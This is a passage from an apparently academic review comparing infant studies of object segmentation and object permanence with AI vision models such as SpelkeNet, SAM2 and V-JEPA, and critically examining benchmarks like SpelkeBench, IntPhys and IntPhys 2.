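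Venkatesh and colleagues also built a segmenter, SpelkeNet, which has 7 billion parameters. It learned mainly from about 7,000 hours of video to predict optical flow, which is how far and in which direction each patch of an image moves from one frame to the next. Its training included no outlines of objects. To find an object in a still photograph, the researchers give it a "virtual poke":

1. They tell the network that the camera is still, so any motion must come from things in the scene.
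2. For each patch of the image, they add up the probabilities that the network assigns to all movements above a minimum size. The result is a map of what is likely to move, with high values on a cup and low values on a wall.
3. They pick a point with a high value, or use a point that the benchmark supplies.
4. They poke that point by telling the network that the patch there moves a certain distance in a certain direction.
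5. The network fills in the motion of the other patches in random order, taking into account the ones it has already filled in.
6. The researchers repeat this for eight directions, with three completions for each.
7. For each pixel, they calculate the dot product of the poke and the pixel's predicted motion, and average it over all the pokes.
8. An automatic threshold separates the pixels with high averages from the rest. Those pixels are the segment.

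The dot product is positive if a pixel moves in the direction of the poke, negative if it moves the opposite way, and zero if it stays still or moves at right angles. If the researchers poke a cup one unit to the right and the network predicts that another part of the cup will move 0.9 units to the right, that part scores 0.9. Suppose the network also expects a passing car to move 0.5 units to the right whatever happens to the cup. The car scores 0.5 when the poke is to the right and −0.5 when it is to the left, so its average is zero and it drops out of the segment.

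Random completions help with the example of the hand, which could move alone or with the whole person. An earlier method, the Counterfactual World Model, made a single prediction for each poke, so it blurred these two futures together. SpelkeNet can produce each of them on different runs. The final segment then contains the pixels that move with the poke most consistently, though there may still be no single right outline for a hand.

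Like the child in Spelke's account, SpelkeNet learns from moving scenes and applies what it has learned to still ones. But its segments are not always Spelke objects. When Venkatesh and colleagues poked the bottom of a stack, the segment included everything resting on top. They take this as a sign that the network has some grasp of support, and they may be right. The same behavior means that poking the plate would probably return the plate, the food and the napkin as one segment.

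### SpelkeNet and Segment Anything compared

Venkatesh and colleagues compared SpelkeNet with SAM2, the second Segment Anything model, on two tasks. In the first, each system was given a point on an object and had to return the whole object. In the second, it had to find all the objects in an image without any prompts. For the second task, they also calculated average precision, the share of a system's regions that matched a real object.

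| Task and measure | SAM2 | SpelkeNet |
|---|---|---|
| With a point: average recall | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| With a point: mean IoU | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Without a point: average recall | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Without a point: mean IoU | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Without a point: average precision | 0.11 | 0.35 |

SpelkeNet did better than SAM2 when given a point to start from. Without one, SAM2 found more of the objects and outlined them more accurately, but it also produced many regions that matched nothing in the answer key. SAM2 can evidently outline many movable things, but it cannot identify which of its regions they are, and it was not trained to.

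This also affects how to interpret SAM2's score in the first task. SAM2 proposes several regions for each point, because a click on a logo might mean the logo or the bottle, and gives each region a confidence rating. *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published in June, compared ways of choosing among these regions. The region with the highest confidence had a mean IoU of 0.62, a random one 0.59 and the one with the lowest confidence 0.50. The paper did not report the score for the region that fitted the object best. If that score were much higher, SAM2's main difficulty would be guessing what the click meant.

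The follow-up describes a broader system, PSI, whose scores when given a point match SpelkeNet's to three decimal places (0.541 for recall and 0.681 for IoU). It therefore shows no progress on that task, but it strengthens the evidence for the earlier result. PSI's lead over SAM2 in mean IoU was 0.058, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.038 to 0.077. A version trained on video without optical flow scored only 0.576, which suggests that explicit information about motion helped a lot. In a simplified set-up, increasing the number of pokes from one to eight raised mean IoU from 0.59 to 0.68.

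Both papers used SAM2, a 2024 model. Meta's SAM 3, released in November 2025, also accepts a short phrase and outlines everything in the image that fits it. The word "bottle" could clarify that a click on the logo refers to the whole bottle, but someone would still have to supply the word. Neither paper tested SAM 3, so SpelkeNet may not outperform newer models as it did SAM2.

There is some evidence that segments of this kind are useful outside SpelkeBench. In the 2025 paper, Venkatesh and colleagues used them to edit photographs. A user clicks on an object and says how it should move or turn, and an image editor produces the new picture. On 100 photographs, the overlap between the moved object and its correct new position was 0.78 when the editor used SpelkeNet's segments and 0.63 when it used SAM's. Three other editors also did better with SpelkeNet's segments. This is modest evidence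 of predictive validity. However, the task starts with someone pointing at an object, and it doesn't require understanding what would happen if the object hit something.

### Object discovery and question answering

Good segmentation would be more interesting if it also helped systems reason about what they see. In *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) looked for this link in object-centric models. These models are usually scored on object discovery, which means dividing up a scene without training labels. Singh and colleagues connected each model to a language model, which received only seven slots from each photograph. They trained the combined model to follow instructions about images, then tested it on several sets of questions.

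The model that was best at discovery did not give the best answers. FT-DINOSAUR had a higher mean IoU on COCO than the older DINOSAURv2 (34.5% against 27.3%), but it answered fewer questions correctly on a standard test (61.0% against 63.8%). Across four models, the rank correlation between discovery and accuracy was −0.2. Singh and colleagues also compared eight models on another set of questions, using two language models. They report correlations of 0.35 and 0.50, but the scores in their table give about −0.26 and −0.29. Eight models are too few to establish a correlation of that size in either direction. Discovery scores have therefore not been much use for predicting answers, but these results don't show that better segmentation makes answers worse.

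FT-DINOSAUR also differs from the other models in that its image encoder was retrained, while theirs stayed fixed. This difference has little to do with segmentation, but Singh and colleagues suspect that it made the model's representations less general. When they added two training objectives to a single model, its mean IoU rose from 47.9% to 56.9% and its accuracy on the standard test from 62.1% to 65.6%. Segmentation and accuracy can therefore improve together, at least within one design.

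Question answering is not an ideal measure of object understanding, because a system can answer many questions about a photograph without representing separate objects. A language model that received random noise in place of the image still got 44.7% on the standard test. With DINOv2, an image encoder that does not divide the scene into objects, the score was 71.2%. This was higher than with any object-centric model, although DINOv2 supplied 196 vectors and the object-centric models supplied seven.

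Singh and colleagues therefore propose a metric that gives credit for a correct answer only to the extent that it came from the right part of the image. They call it attribution-aware grounded accuracy (AwGA):

AwGA = (1/*N*) Σ 1(*ŷ* = *y*) × mIoU(TopK(*A*), *G*).

The sum runs over *N* questions. The term 1(*ŷ* = *y*) is 1 if the model's answer *ŷ* matches the correct answer *y*, and 0 otherwise. *G* is the region covered by the objects the question is about, and *K* is the number of those objects. To find TopK(*A*), the researchers calculate how strongly the model's output would respond to a small change in each slot, then merge the regions of the *K* slots with the strongest effect.

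For the question "Is the cup to the left of the plate?", *K* is 2. If the model answers correctly and its two most influential slots overlap with the cup and plate by 0.5, the question adds 0.5 to the sum. If those slots cover the wall and the ceiling, a correct answer adds nothing. An older metric, grounded accuracy, also multiplies correctness by overlap, but it doesn't depend on which slots influenced the answer, so a model could get credit for outlining the cup perfectly even if it used the slot covering the wall to answer.

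The model with the highest AwGA answered 71.4% of questions correctly, but its grounded accuracy was 41.3% and its AwGA only 15.9%. This suggests that the models often reach correct answers using slots that don't match the relevant objects. However, part of the drop may come from how the researchers measured influence. When they used another common method, the scores fell by about a third, although the models stayed in a similar order. The researchers also used SAM2 to turn hand-drawn boxes into the outlines in the answer key, so a test meant to go beyond segmentation scores still depends on where one segmentation model places boundaries.

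### Newborn chicks and artificial agents

In each of these tests, people supplied a click, a set of outlines or a list of questions. Newborn animals have to pick out objects without such help. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024) compared newborn chicks with artificial agents that had the same visual experience.

The chick data come from Wood and Wood (2021), in *One-Shot Object Parsing in Newborn Chicks*. They hatched 35 chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For five days, each chick saw only one object, a virtual shape turning in front of a single background picture. Chicks imprint on an object they see early in life and try to stay near it, so they measured recognition by where each chick spent its time. They showed the familiar object on one screen and a new object on the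 other, with different combinations of backgrounds, and turned both objects by up to 60 degrees from the familiar view.

The chicks spent significantly more time with the familiar object in every combination of backgrounds and at every angle, even when the familiar object had a new background and the new object had the familiar one. Because the object and its original background had always appeared together, a chick that learned only which features occur together would have had no reason to treat the object as separate, and should have failed to recognize it when the background changed.

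Garimella and colleagues built virtual copies of the chambers and put artificial chicks in them. Each agent saw through a 64 × 64 pixel camera and got more reward the larger the object appeared in its view, so approaching the object increased its reward. The researchers tried vision networks of three sizes, a network with memory, a filter that passed on only changes between frames, and ten times as much training. Nearly all the agents learned to approach the object, but none recognised it reliably on new backgrounds. When both objects had the familiar background, or both had a new one, the basic agents did no better than chance.

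Agents with pretrained image encoders also failed, including ones that used the original Segment Anything model and DINOv2. Yet parts of these encoders did separate the object from the background. Garimella and colleagues suspect that the agents had the features they needed but did not learn which ones to use. This would be the same problem that SAM2 had on SpelkeBench, where the right regions were often present but nothing marked them as the objects.

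The comparison controls experience better than most, but it does not isolate segmentation. The agents' reward never depended on telling the object from its background, so they could earn it by approaching the whole scene. The chicks had an evolved visual system and probably other motives as well. They may also have used the object's motion against the still background, much as four-month-olds use the motion of a half-hidden rod. If so, motion information alone is not enough, because the agents with the frame-difference filter failed too.

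The results on viewpoint are more mixed. In Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, machines were also worse than chicks at recognising an object from new angles. But *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* describes networks that, like chicks, learned from very limited visual experience to recognise familiar objects despite large changes in appearance. This is a different ability from separating an object from the only background it has ever appeared against, and no later model appears to have passed the background test. The 2024 agents are weak evidence about what current systems could do, but nobody seems to have shown that current systems would succeed.

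### Which part of perceptual grouping the scores measure

Segmentation scores are good evidence that a system can find the edges of a thing once something else has picked it out. A click picks out the thing on SpelkeBench, and the answer key does so for the foreground ARI. Perceptual grouping also includes deciding which parts of the scene are things. Tests that provide no click and penalise surplus regions come closer to measuring that, and the systems do much worse on them.

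The scores also depend mostly on static cues. SpelkeBench uses still photographs, so a system can benefit from common motion, the cue that young babies rely on most, only through what it learned earlier. Video benchmarks show motion, but colour and texture usually mark the same boundaries, so a model may not need the motion. To show whether a model uses motion, a test would have to include things like the camouflaged moth, whose outline appears only when it flutters.

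An outline normally covers only the visible part of an object. If a box hides the middle of a rod, a segmenter can group the two visible ends by giving them the same label. Its output can't show whether it represents the rod as continuing behind the box, because the pixels there belong to the box.

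## Surprise at impossible events as a measure

Researchers can test whether a baby or a model represents something hidden by showing an event that would be possible only if the hidden thing were gone. If the baby or model responds differently to a matched event that is possible, they infer that it expected the thing to still be there. Psychologists call this the violation-of-expectation method, and they measure how long babies look at each event. AI researchers have adapted it for video models by measuring prediction error instead.

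### The rotating screen

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, introduced the method as a way to test babies too young to pass Piaget's search task. The babies first watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they habituated to it. The experimenters then put a box behind the screen, so that the rising screen hid it. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the box, while in the impossible event it kept going through the space where the box had been. The babies looked reliably longer at the impossible event.

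A baby would find that event odd only if she represented the box while it was hidden and expected one solid thing to stop another. The experiment therefore tests permanence and solidity together. If the babies had looked equally long at both events, the result would not have shown which concept they lacked.

Habituation also served as a control. The impossible event repeated the full swing that the babies had already seen many times, while the possible event showed a new, shorter swing. A baby who noticed only the screen's movement and preferred new things should have looked longer at the possible event. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, found the same effect with a similar procedure at four and a half months. At three and a half months, only the babies who habituated quickly showed it.

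### The dispute over looking time

Critics accept that the babies looked longer but dispute the reason. Babies sometimes prefer to look at what is familiar, so they may have looked longer at the full swing because they had seen it before, not because it was impossible. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants*, tested this explanation with 36 babies. Each baby first got used to one of three events: a 180-degree swing with no block, a 120-degree swing that stopped at a block, or a 180-degree swing that seemed to pass through a block. All the babies then saw these three events and a 120-degree swing with no block.

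If impossible events attract attention, babies should have looked longer when the screen appeared to swing through the block, whatever they had watched first. Bogartz and colleagues concluded instead that preferences for novelty and familiarity determined how long the babies looked. This is a serious objection to the 1985 experiment, but it doesn't automatically apply to experiments with other displays.

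Paulus (2022) argues that psychologists should stop using the method, while Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) defend it in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*. They review the criticisms and rebuttals, and warn readers against "a priori skepticism" about five decades of findings. Their defense is not neutral, since Baillargeon helped invent the method.

The defenders' best evidence is what babies do after the event. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) describe experiments in which babies could handle the object they had just seen. They were more likely to bang an object that had seemed to pass through something solid, and more likely to drop one that had seemed to defy gravity. Follow-up experiments ruled out perceptual novelty and general arousal as causes. When the experimenters gave babies an explanation for the event, such as a hole in the wall that had let a car through, the babies no longer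 preferred the surprising object.

A simple preference for new sights would not explain why babies bang one toy and drop another. But this evidence supports the method in general more than any particular looking-time result. Experimenters also can never remove novelty completely, because impossible events don't happen in ordinary life and so are always new in some sense. Liu, Lydic and Mei (2024) still describe the causes of longer looking as "hotly debated".

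### Prediction error as surprise

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied the method to V-JEPA. Its encoder turns video into a representation, and its predictor fills in the hidden parts. The test works as follows:

1. The researchers take two videos that match except for one event. In both, a ball rolls behind a screen. In the possible video it comes out on the other side, and in the impossible one it never does.
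2. They freeze the trained model and give it the first few frames of a short window, typically 16 frames long.
3. The predictor produces a representation of the remaining frames.
4. The encoder produces a representation of what those frames actually show.
5. The researchers measure the distance between the two representations. This is the prediction error for the window.
6. They move the window along by two frames and repeat the process to the end of the video, then average the errors.
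7. They calculate *S* = error(impossible) − error(possible). If *S* is above zero, the model gets the pair right. Guessing would give 50%.

Suppose each video has three windows. The errors for the possible video are 0.55, 0.57 and 0.56, which average 0.560. The impossible video is identical for the first two windows, so its errors there are the same. In the third window the ball fails to appear and the error is 0.584, which raises the average to 0.568. *S* is 0.008, and the model gets the pair right.

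These are realistic sizes. On permanence pairs from the IntPhys benchmark, V-JEPA's average *S* was 0.0078. The errors for the possible videos averaged 0.560, with a standard deviation of about 0.016, so ordinary differences between scenes were about twice as large as the effect of the impossible event. This is why the videos have to come in pairs. Garrido and colleagues judged single videos by their largest error instead of their average error, which separated possible from impossible events better.

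The researchers showed vision-language models both videos and asked which one broke the laws of physics.

### IntPhys and InfLevel

IntPhys uses simple simulated scenes to test permanence, continuity and shape constancy, the expectation that objects keep their shape. InfLevel uses films of a person handling real objects. It covers continuity, solidity and gravity, according to Weihs and Kembhavi's *Is AI smarter than an infant*. Its continuity items show objects appearing or disappearing, so Garrido and colleagues count them as tests of permanence. In one gravity item, a person drops a ball into a cup whose bottom has been cut out. The ball should fall to the ground, but in the impossible version it stays in the cup. None of the models that Weihs and Kembhavi describe could consistently distinguish possible from impossible videos, and some often scored the impossible ones as less unusual.

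V-JEPA did much better than those earlier models on IntPhys, but only modestly better than chance on InfLevel. Garrido and colleagues report 98% on IntPhys, 62% on InfLevel and 66% on GRASP, a third benchmark, made from simulations. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored only slightly above untrained networks. Gemini's low score may be partly because it refused to choose a video 10–15% of the time, and the researchers counted each refusal as an error. Qwen2-VL always chose, but it usually gave the two answers nearly equal probabilities.

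Garrido and colleagues trained a smaller V-JEPA five times and compared it with 20 untrained networks on individual principles. On permanence, the trained models averaged 86% on IntPhys and 72% on InfLevel, while the untrained networks scored between 51% and 53%. On solidity, the trained models did not significantly outperform the untrained networks in either GRASP or InfLevel. A five-month-old needs both permanence and solidity to find the rotating screen odd, so these results match only half of what Baillargeon and colleagues inferred about babies.

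The InfLevel failures on solidity and gravity are hard to interpret because the tests depend on an earlier clip that shows whether the cup has a bottom, and V-JEPA handles only three or four seconds of video at a time. It may have failed because of its short memory. On GRASP, untrained networks averaged 58% on the support items, so some of its videos evidently contain cues unrelated to physics.

Garrido and colleagues attribute V-JEPA's success to predicting representations instead of pixels, but a later result makes this less clear. In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) tested Cosmos, a model built to generate video, on IntPhys, and it scored 85%. They class Cosmos as a pixel predictor because its representation is used to reconstruct images, although the model makes its predictions in that representation. Either way, a model can do well on IntPhys without V-JEPA's kind of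 training.

### IntPhys 2 and the results of 2026

Bordes and colleagues made IntPhys 2 because V-JEPA had nearly solved the original IntPhys. IntPhys 2 has 1,416 videos of realistic scenes, many with a moving camera, and objects stay hidden for longer than in the original. Its four conditions are permanence, immutability (objects keep their shape and structure), continuity and solidity.

Each scene has four videos. In one, a silver ball rolls down a path towards a brick and bounces off it. In another, the ball passes straight through the brick. The other two videos show the same two paths with no brick, so the straight path is now possible and the bounce is impossible. A model that had more error for one of the paths, with or without the brick, would get one pair right and the other wrong.

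The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The main-set figures for models are their best results across different settings.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
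| Cosmos | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |

V-JEPA scored 98.3% on IntPhys but only 53.8% on a benchmark that tests much the same principles by the same method. A high IntPhys score is therefore a poor predictor of performance, even on other computer-generated videos. Bordes and colleagues suspect that the models can't remember hidden objects for long enough. The models also did badly when the camera was still, so camera movement doesn't fully explain the low scores. Some results within conditions were better, such as V-JEPA 2's 75% on continuity with a moving camera. But *From Priors to Perception* (2026) counts only 240 continuity videos in the main set, including both fixed and moving cameras, and the researchers had picked the best settings for each group.

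Meta FAIR's leaderboard for the held-out videos gives 92.44% as the human score to match. The largest published improvement is on the main set, where Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, report 93.3% from image encoders never trained on video. They put each frame through an encoder separately, turning the video into a series of points, and measure how unevenly the series moves and turns. They count the video with the more irregular path as the impossible one.

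Individually, the four encoders scored between 58.8% and 61.7%. A majority vote gave 77.5%, and letting the most confident encoder decide each pair gave the 93.3%. That last figure is surprisingly high, because the most confident encoder would have to be right on almost every pair. If four encoders of this accuracy made independent errors, at least one would be right on about 98% of pairs, so counting a pair as solved whenever any encoder got it right would give a similar result. When Internò and colleagues used one threshold across all the videos, this combination had an area under the ROC curve of 82%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

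The single-encoder scores may matter more for interpreting the benchmark. An encoder that processes one frame at a time cannot form expectations about the next, yet each of these encoders scored slightly higher than V-JEPA 2's prediction error. Internò and colleagues don't claim that the encoders represent physics, and they point out that their measure treats a video the same whether it plays forwards or backwards. A score of around 60% on IntPhys 2 is therefore weak evidence of physical expectations in any model.

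Trained probes do little better. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports accuracies of about 55% to 68% on IntPhys 2 for every model it probed, including video generators. These 2026 papers don't show how well the newest vision-language models would do, because the language-model scores in the table are for models from 2024 and 2025.

### Where the error occurs

*S* averages the error over the whole frame and over time, so it can be positive even if the model has no extra error at the violation. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, tested for this in November. They marked the first frame at which the key object differed between the two videos and, in each later frame, the patches where it differed. They then calculated *S* twice, once over all the patches after that point and once over the marked patches alone.

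The local and overall scores can easily disagree. V-JEPA divides each frame into 196 patches. If the error in the impossible video is 0.07 higher in the 10 patches covering a violation and 0.02 lower in the other 186, the overall score is (10 × 0.07 − 186 × 0.02)/196, or about −0.015. The model then gets the pair wrong, even though its error is clearly higher where the violation occurs. One of Xu and Cai's real pairs had similar scores, 0.069 locally and −0.017 overall.

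They compared the scores on 150 pairs from Physical Concepts, an older set of simulated videos.

| | Correct locally | Wrong locally |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 47 | 19 |
| Wrong overall | 24 | 60 |

The verdict changed on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. Of the 66 pairs that the model got right overall, 19 had no extra error where the violation was. The model got those 19 right for the wrong reason, like a baby who looks longer at an impossible event because a lamp is flickering in the corner. Success of this kind gives no reason to expect success in a different setting.

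Accuracy alone would not reveal the problem, because the two kinds of disagreement nearly cancel out. The model was right on 44% of pairs by the overall score and 47% by the local score. Both figures are below chance, which limits what this example can show. They were measured partway through Xu and Cai's training of a small V-JEPA on footage from cameras worn by young children. The two scores agreed on about 89% of pairs both before training and at the end, when accuracy was still near 50%, so agreement between them is not evidence of understanding either.

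The problem is not confined to this model. A model trained on a different set of children's head-camera videos fell from about 80% to 54% on continuity when Xu and Cai scored only the violation, so most of its apparent success had come from elsewhere in the frame. A much larger V-JEPA, trained on two million ordinary videos, instead rose from about 68% to 73%.

Local scoring is a useful check, but it can mislead. If a ball vanishes, the marked patches show a ball in the possible video and plain background in the impossible one, and the background may be easier to predict. In one IntPhys pair, three models had more error at the marked patches in the possible video. Xu and Cai suggest the object's movement there may be the cause, though they haven't tested this. Researchers can now make some of these checks on IntPhys 2 as well, since *PhysTrace* (2026) adds labels for when each violation happens.

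### Error that follows motion

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, separated motion from lawfulness more directly. They simulated a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. The sphere then either stopped at the platform's height or kept falling. V-JEPA 2 saw the first 12 frames and predicted the other 36.

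| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

In both settings, V-JEPA 2's error was higher on average when the sphere stopped. The model would therefore pass a benchmark that included only the opening, and would seem to understand that things fall without support. With the platform, the same tendency gives the wrong answer, because the error is lower when the sphere passes through solid material.

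Hristov and colleagues also chose an error threshold on separate scenes and used it to classify single videos as possible or impossible. Accuracy was 81% with the opening but 27% with the platform. The threshold wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos as impossible, including every one in which the sphere landed on the platform. In another experiment, still videos made by repeating a single frame had higher average error than the originals. Changing the colours throughout a clip lowered the error.

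Despite these results, V-JEPA 2 may have some physical knowledge. When Hristov and colleagues trained a probe on its representations, the probe distinguished possible from impossible IntPhys 2 videos with 58% accuracy, while probes on VideoMAEv2 and on simple colour and motion statistics performed at chance. The falling sphere is only one kind of event, but it shows that prediction error can vary with something other than whether an event is possible, and that a researcher who tested only one setting wouldn't notice.

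### The infant and machine inferences compared

Psychologists infer what a baby expected from how long she looks, and they can be wrong if she is bored or still interested in what is familiar. Researchers calculate prediction error directly from a prediction and an outcome, which avoids these problems. However, the error covers everything the representation encodes, including colour and texture, so a large error may not concern the object. The error also has no effect on what a frozen V-JEPA does next. The babies that Stahl and Kibbe describe chose different actions after different violations, which is better evidence that they had noticed what went wrong.

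AI researchers can control their experiments far more tightly than psychologists can. They can match two videos frame by frame up to the violation. They can also test an untrained copy of the same network to check how much of the result comes from the videos rather than from training, whereas psychologists can't test a five-month-old who has had no experience. The four-video design is another safeguard. If V-JEPA 2's error on IntPhys 2 depended only on how objects moved, the model would score 50%, not far below the 57.5% it got. IntPhys uses a similar design, so a simple preference for one kind of motion cannot explain V-JEPA's 98% there.

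Garrido and colleagues gave their models an advantage that babies do not have. In most of their tests, they set the number of frames the model saw before predicting to whatever gave the best score on each principle. They acknowledge that nobody tells a baby which principle an experiment is testing. When they used two frames throughout, V-JEPA scored lower but still beat chance.

It is easier to establish what a model has already seen than what a baby has, since nobody has recorded a baby's first months in full. V-JEPA had not trained on any of the benchmarks. This matters because the training videos that come with IntPhys show only possible events, as *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) notes. A model trained on those videos could learn what usually happens in IntPhys scenes and have a large error for anything else.

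Garrido and colleagues also varied the amount of training video. With only 128 hours of unique footage, V-JEPA scored over 70% on every IntPhys principle. They conclude that a system can acquire intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects. The result shows that a model can pass IntPhys without having Spelke's principles programmed in, but it is little evidence of how babies come to expect a box to stop a screen. The 128-hour model was trained on the same footage repeatedly, for the equivalent of 30 years. Xu and Cai's small model, trained on what young children see, got the equivalent of about 1,500 hours and reached only the mid-50s on IntPhys when they scored the violation itself.

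## Permanence and identity: what is kept of a hidden object

Object permanence means representing an object as still existing somewhere while it is out of sight. It differs from object identity, which means taking an object seen now to be the same as, or different from, one seen before. A man who leaves his umbrella in a crowded stand is sure an hour later that it is still there, but he may not know which of six black umbrellas is his, so he has permanence without identity. Surveillance software would have something like the reverse if it deleted its record of everyone who left the frame, then matched them by their coats when they came back.

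### What can pass for permanence

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen, another ball goes into a box that someone carries away, and a hand closes on a coin. A model can correctly predict what happens in some of these cases without representing the hidden object. It might extrapolate the object's last motion, copy the last view of it, or predict that it will reappear because hidden objects generally do, regardless of what happened to this one.

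| What the model does | Ball behind a screen | Ball in a box carried away | Coin in a closed hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks visible objects | Loses the ball | Follows the box, not the ball | Follows the hand, not the coin |
| Extrapolates motion | Right if the ball keeps rolling | Wrong place | Right if the hand stays still |
| Copies the last view | Ball at the screen's edge | Ball where the box closed | Right if the hand stays still |
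| Expects objects to reappear | Right, but also expects a ball if none went in | Right, but also expects a ball in an empty box | Right, but also expects a coin that someone took out |
| Represents the hidden object | Right | Right | Right |

A ball rolling behind a screen is a weak test, because extrapolation is enough to pass it. Hiding the ball in a box and then moving the box rules out extrapolation and copying. Ruling out a general expectation as well requires a box that the ball never entered, or a hand that released a coin just before closing.

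### The belief probe

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, used controls of this kind on V-JEPA 2. The surprise score in IntPhys averages prediction error over the whole picture, so they looked only at what the model predicts for the place where the hidden object should be. They call their method a belief probe:

1. They render two videos of a ball moving along a row. The videos are identical up to a certain frame. After it, the ball carries on in one video and is gone from the other.
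2. From that frame on, they remove the strip containing the ball's path from the model's input. No screen appears in the scene. That part of the video is just missing.
3. The frozen predictor fills in a representation of the missing strip.
4. The frozen encoder represents the same strip from each complete video, one with the ball and one without.
5. At the ball's expected position, they check which of the two representations the prediction is closer to. They repeat this for each two-frame step, which lasts 0.27 seconds.

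The score is the percentage of 60 scenes in which the prediction was closer to the video with the ball. Random guessing would score 50%, but a model without memory should score near zero, because it would fill the strip with background. Xie and Alanwar therefore compared each score with one from scenes in which no ball ever appeared. They also calculated the score for copying the last view.

In the container test, a visible box closes over the ball, moves or stays put, and then opens. One control uses a box that never held a ball. In another, called the exit control, a ball rolls out of the picture just as the box closes, so the video has shown a ball, but there is no reason to expect it in the box.

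The table gives results for the middle-sized of three V-JEPA 2 models, by the time since the ball was last visible.

| Scenes read as "ball present" (%) | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92 | 0 | 18 | 3 |
| – no ball ever shown | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| – copy of the last view | 98 | 100 | 92 | 58 |
| Still ball | 100 | 83 | 63 | 52 |
| – no ball ever shown | 67 | 23 | 7 | 0 |
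| – copy of the last view | 92 | 80 | 98 | 98 |
| Ball in a moving box | – | – | 5 | 2 |
| – box that never held a ball | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| – copy of the last view | – | – | 37 | 35 |

The moving ball was present in 92% of scenes and, one step later, in none. The largest model did little better, with a drop from 98% to 17%. All three models kept a still ball in some scenes, but less often than copying would have. When Xie and Alanwar added a third video in which the ball stopped where it was last seen, the middle-sized model's prediction was still usually closest to the video with no ball.

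The fall from 92% to 0% exaggerates the change in the prediction, because each scene counts only as present or absent. Xie and Alanwar also report a signed distance,

*e* = (*d*<sub>absent</sub> − *d*<sub>present</sub>) / *D*,

where *d*<sub>absent</sub> and *d*<sub>present</sub> are the prediction's distances from the two representations and *D* is the distance between them. A positive *e* means that the prediction is closer to the video with the ball. It fell only from 0.014 to −0.030, while scenes without a ball gave −0.094. Some trace of the ball therefore survived. By another measure, the trace was between 14% and 60% as strong as in a copy of the last view, depending on the situation.

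How quickly a model loses the hidden ball also depends on how much of the scene it can see. V-JEPA 2 was trained with about 90% of each video hidden, but the main test hides only the strip. When Xie and Alanwar also hid 90% of the surroundings, and hid the area ahead of the ball from the start, the middle-sized model kept the ball for 1.1 seconds, while the other two still lost it within 0.3 seconds. This is possibly because the predictor fills a gap from whatever is visible around it at the same moment, and uses earlier frames only when little else is visible. In the original set-up, showing the ball again at the end of the clip changed the prediction only for the step just before it reappeared, from 0% to 15%.

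### Information that the predictor does not use

Poor perception does not explain these failures. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's representations detected a visible ball with 100% accuracy, even when the ball's radius was only four pixels. After a box closed over the ball, a classifier could still tell from the box's representation whether the ball was inside, with 91–100% accuracy for 3.5 seconds. But when Xie and Alanwar applied the encoder's classifier to the predictor's output for the opened box, it found the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after longer delays.

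The information was therefore available, but the predictor did not use it to predict a ball in the box. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, so its representation of the closed box can draw directly on earlier frames in which the ball was visible. This result therefore does not show that the encoder retains information about the ball as time passes.

Two other kinds of model also did badly. VideoMAE, which reconstructs pixels, kept even the largest ball for only about 0.3 seconds. Cosmos, which generates video one piece at a time, gave a mixed result. Xie and Alanwar compared the probabilities it assigned to a box opening to reveal a ball and to the box being empty, and measured the evidence for a ball in nats, the units of a natural logarithm.

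When the box stayed put for about a second, the evidence for a ball was 20.7 nats stronger than in the exit control. When the box moved, the evidence was 2.7 nats weaker than in that control, a difference not clearly different from zero. But it was 20.1 nats stronger than for a box that had never held a ball. Cosmos had apparently learned only that there was a ball somewhere in the scene, though without the exit control it would have seemed to remember what was in the moving box.

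### Permanence training and the IntPhys score

Xie and Alanwar then trained the V-JEPA 2 predictor for 3,000 steps on rendered scenes in which balls went into boxes. Before this training, it predicted the ball in at most 17% of scenes when a box opened. Afterward, it did so in all of them, while the controls stayed at 0–2%. The improvement is not surprising, because the training and test scenes came from the same software, but the model also scored 85–97% with natural backgrounds.

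The same training raised the model's IntPhys score from 84.2% to 93.3%, but the control training weakens this as evidence that IntPhys measures permanence. One control used the same scenes but never required the model to predict the inside of an opened box. Another froze every object in place. In a third, every object jumped to a new random position in each frame, so the model could not learn that objects persist.

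| Training | IntPhys, two context frames | IntPhys, minimum rule | Ball in a box | Moving ball after 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 70.0 | 0–17 | 3 |
| Containers | 93.3 | 91.4 | 100 | – |
| Moving objects, no container task | 94.3 | 93.3 | 0–30 | 88 |
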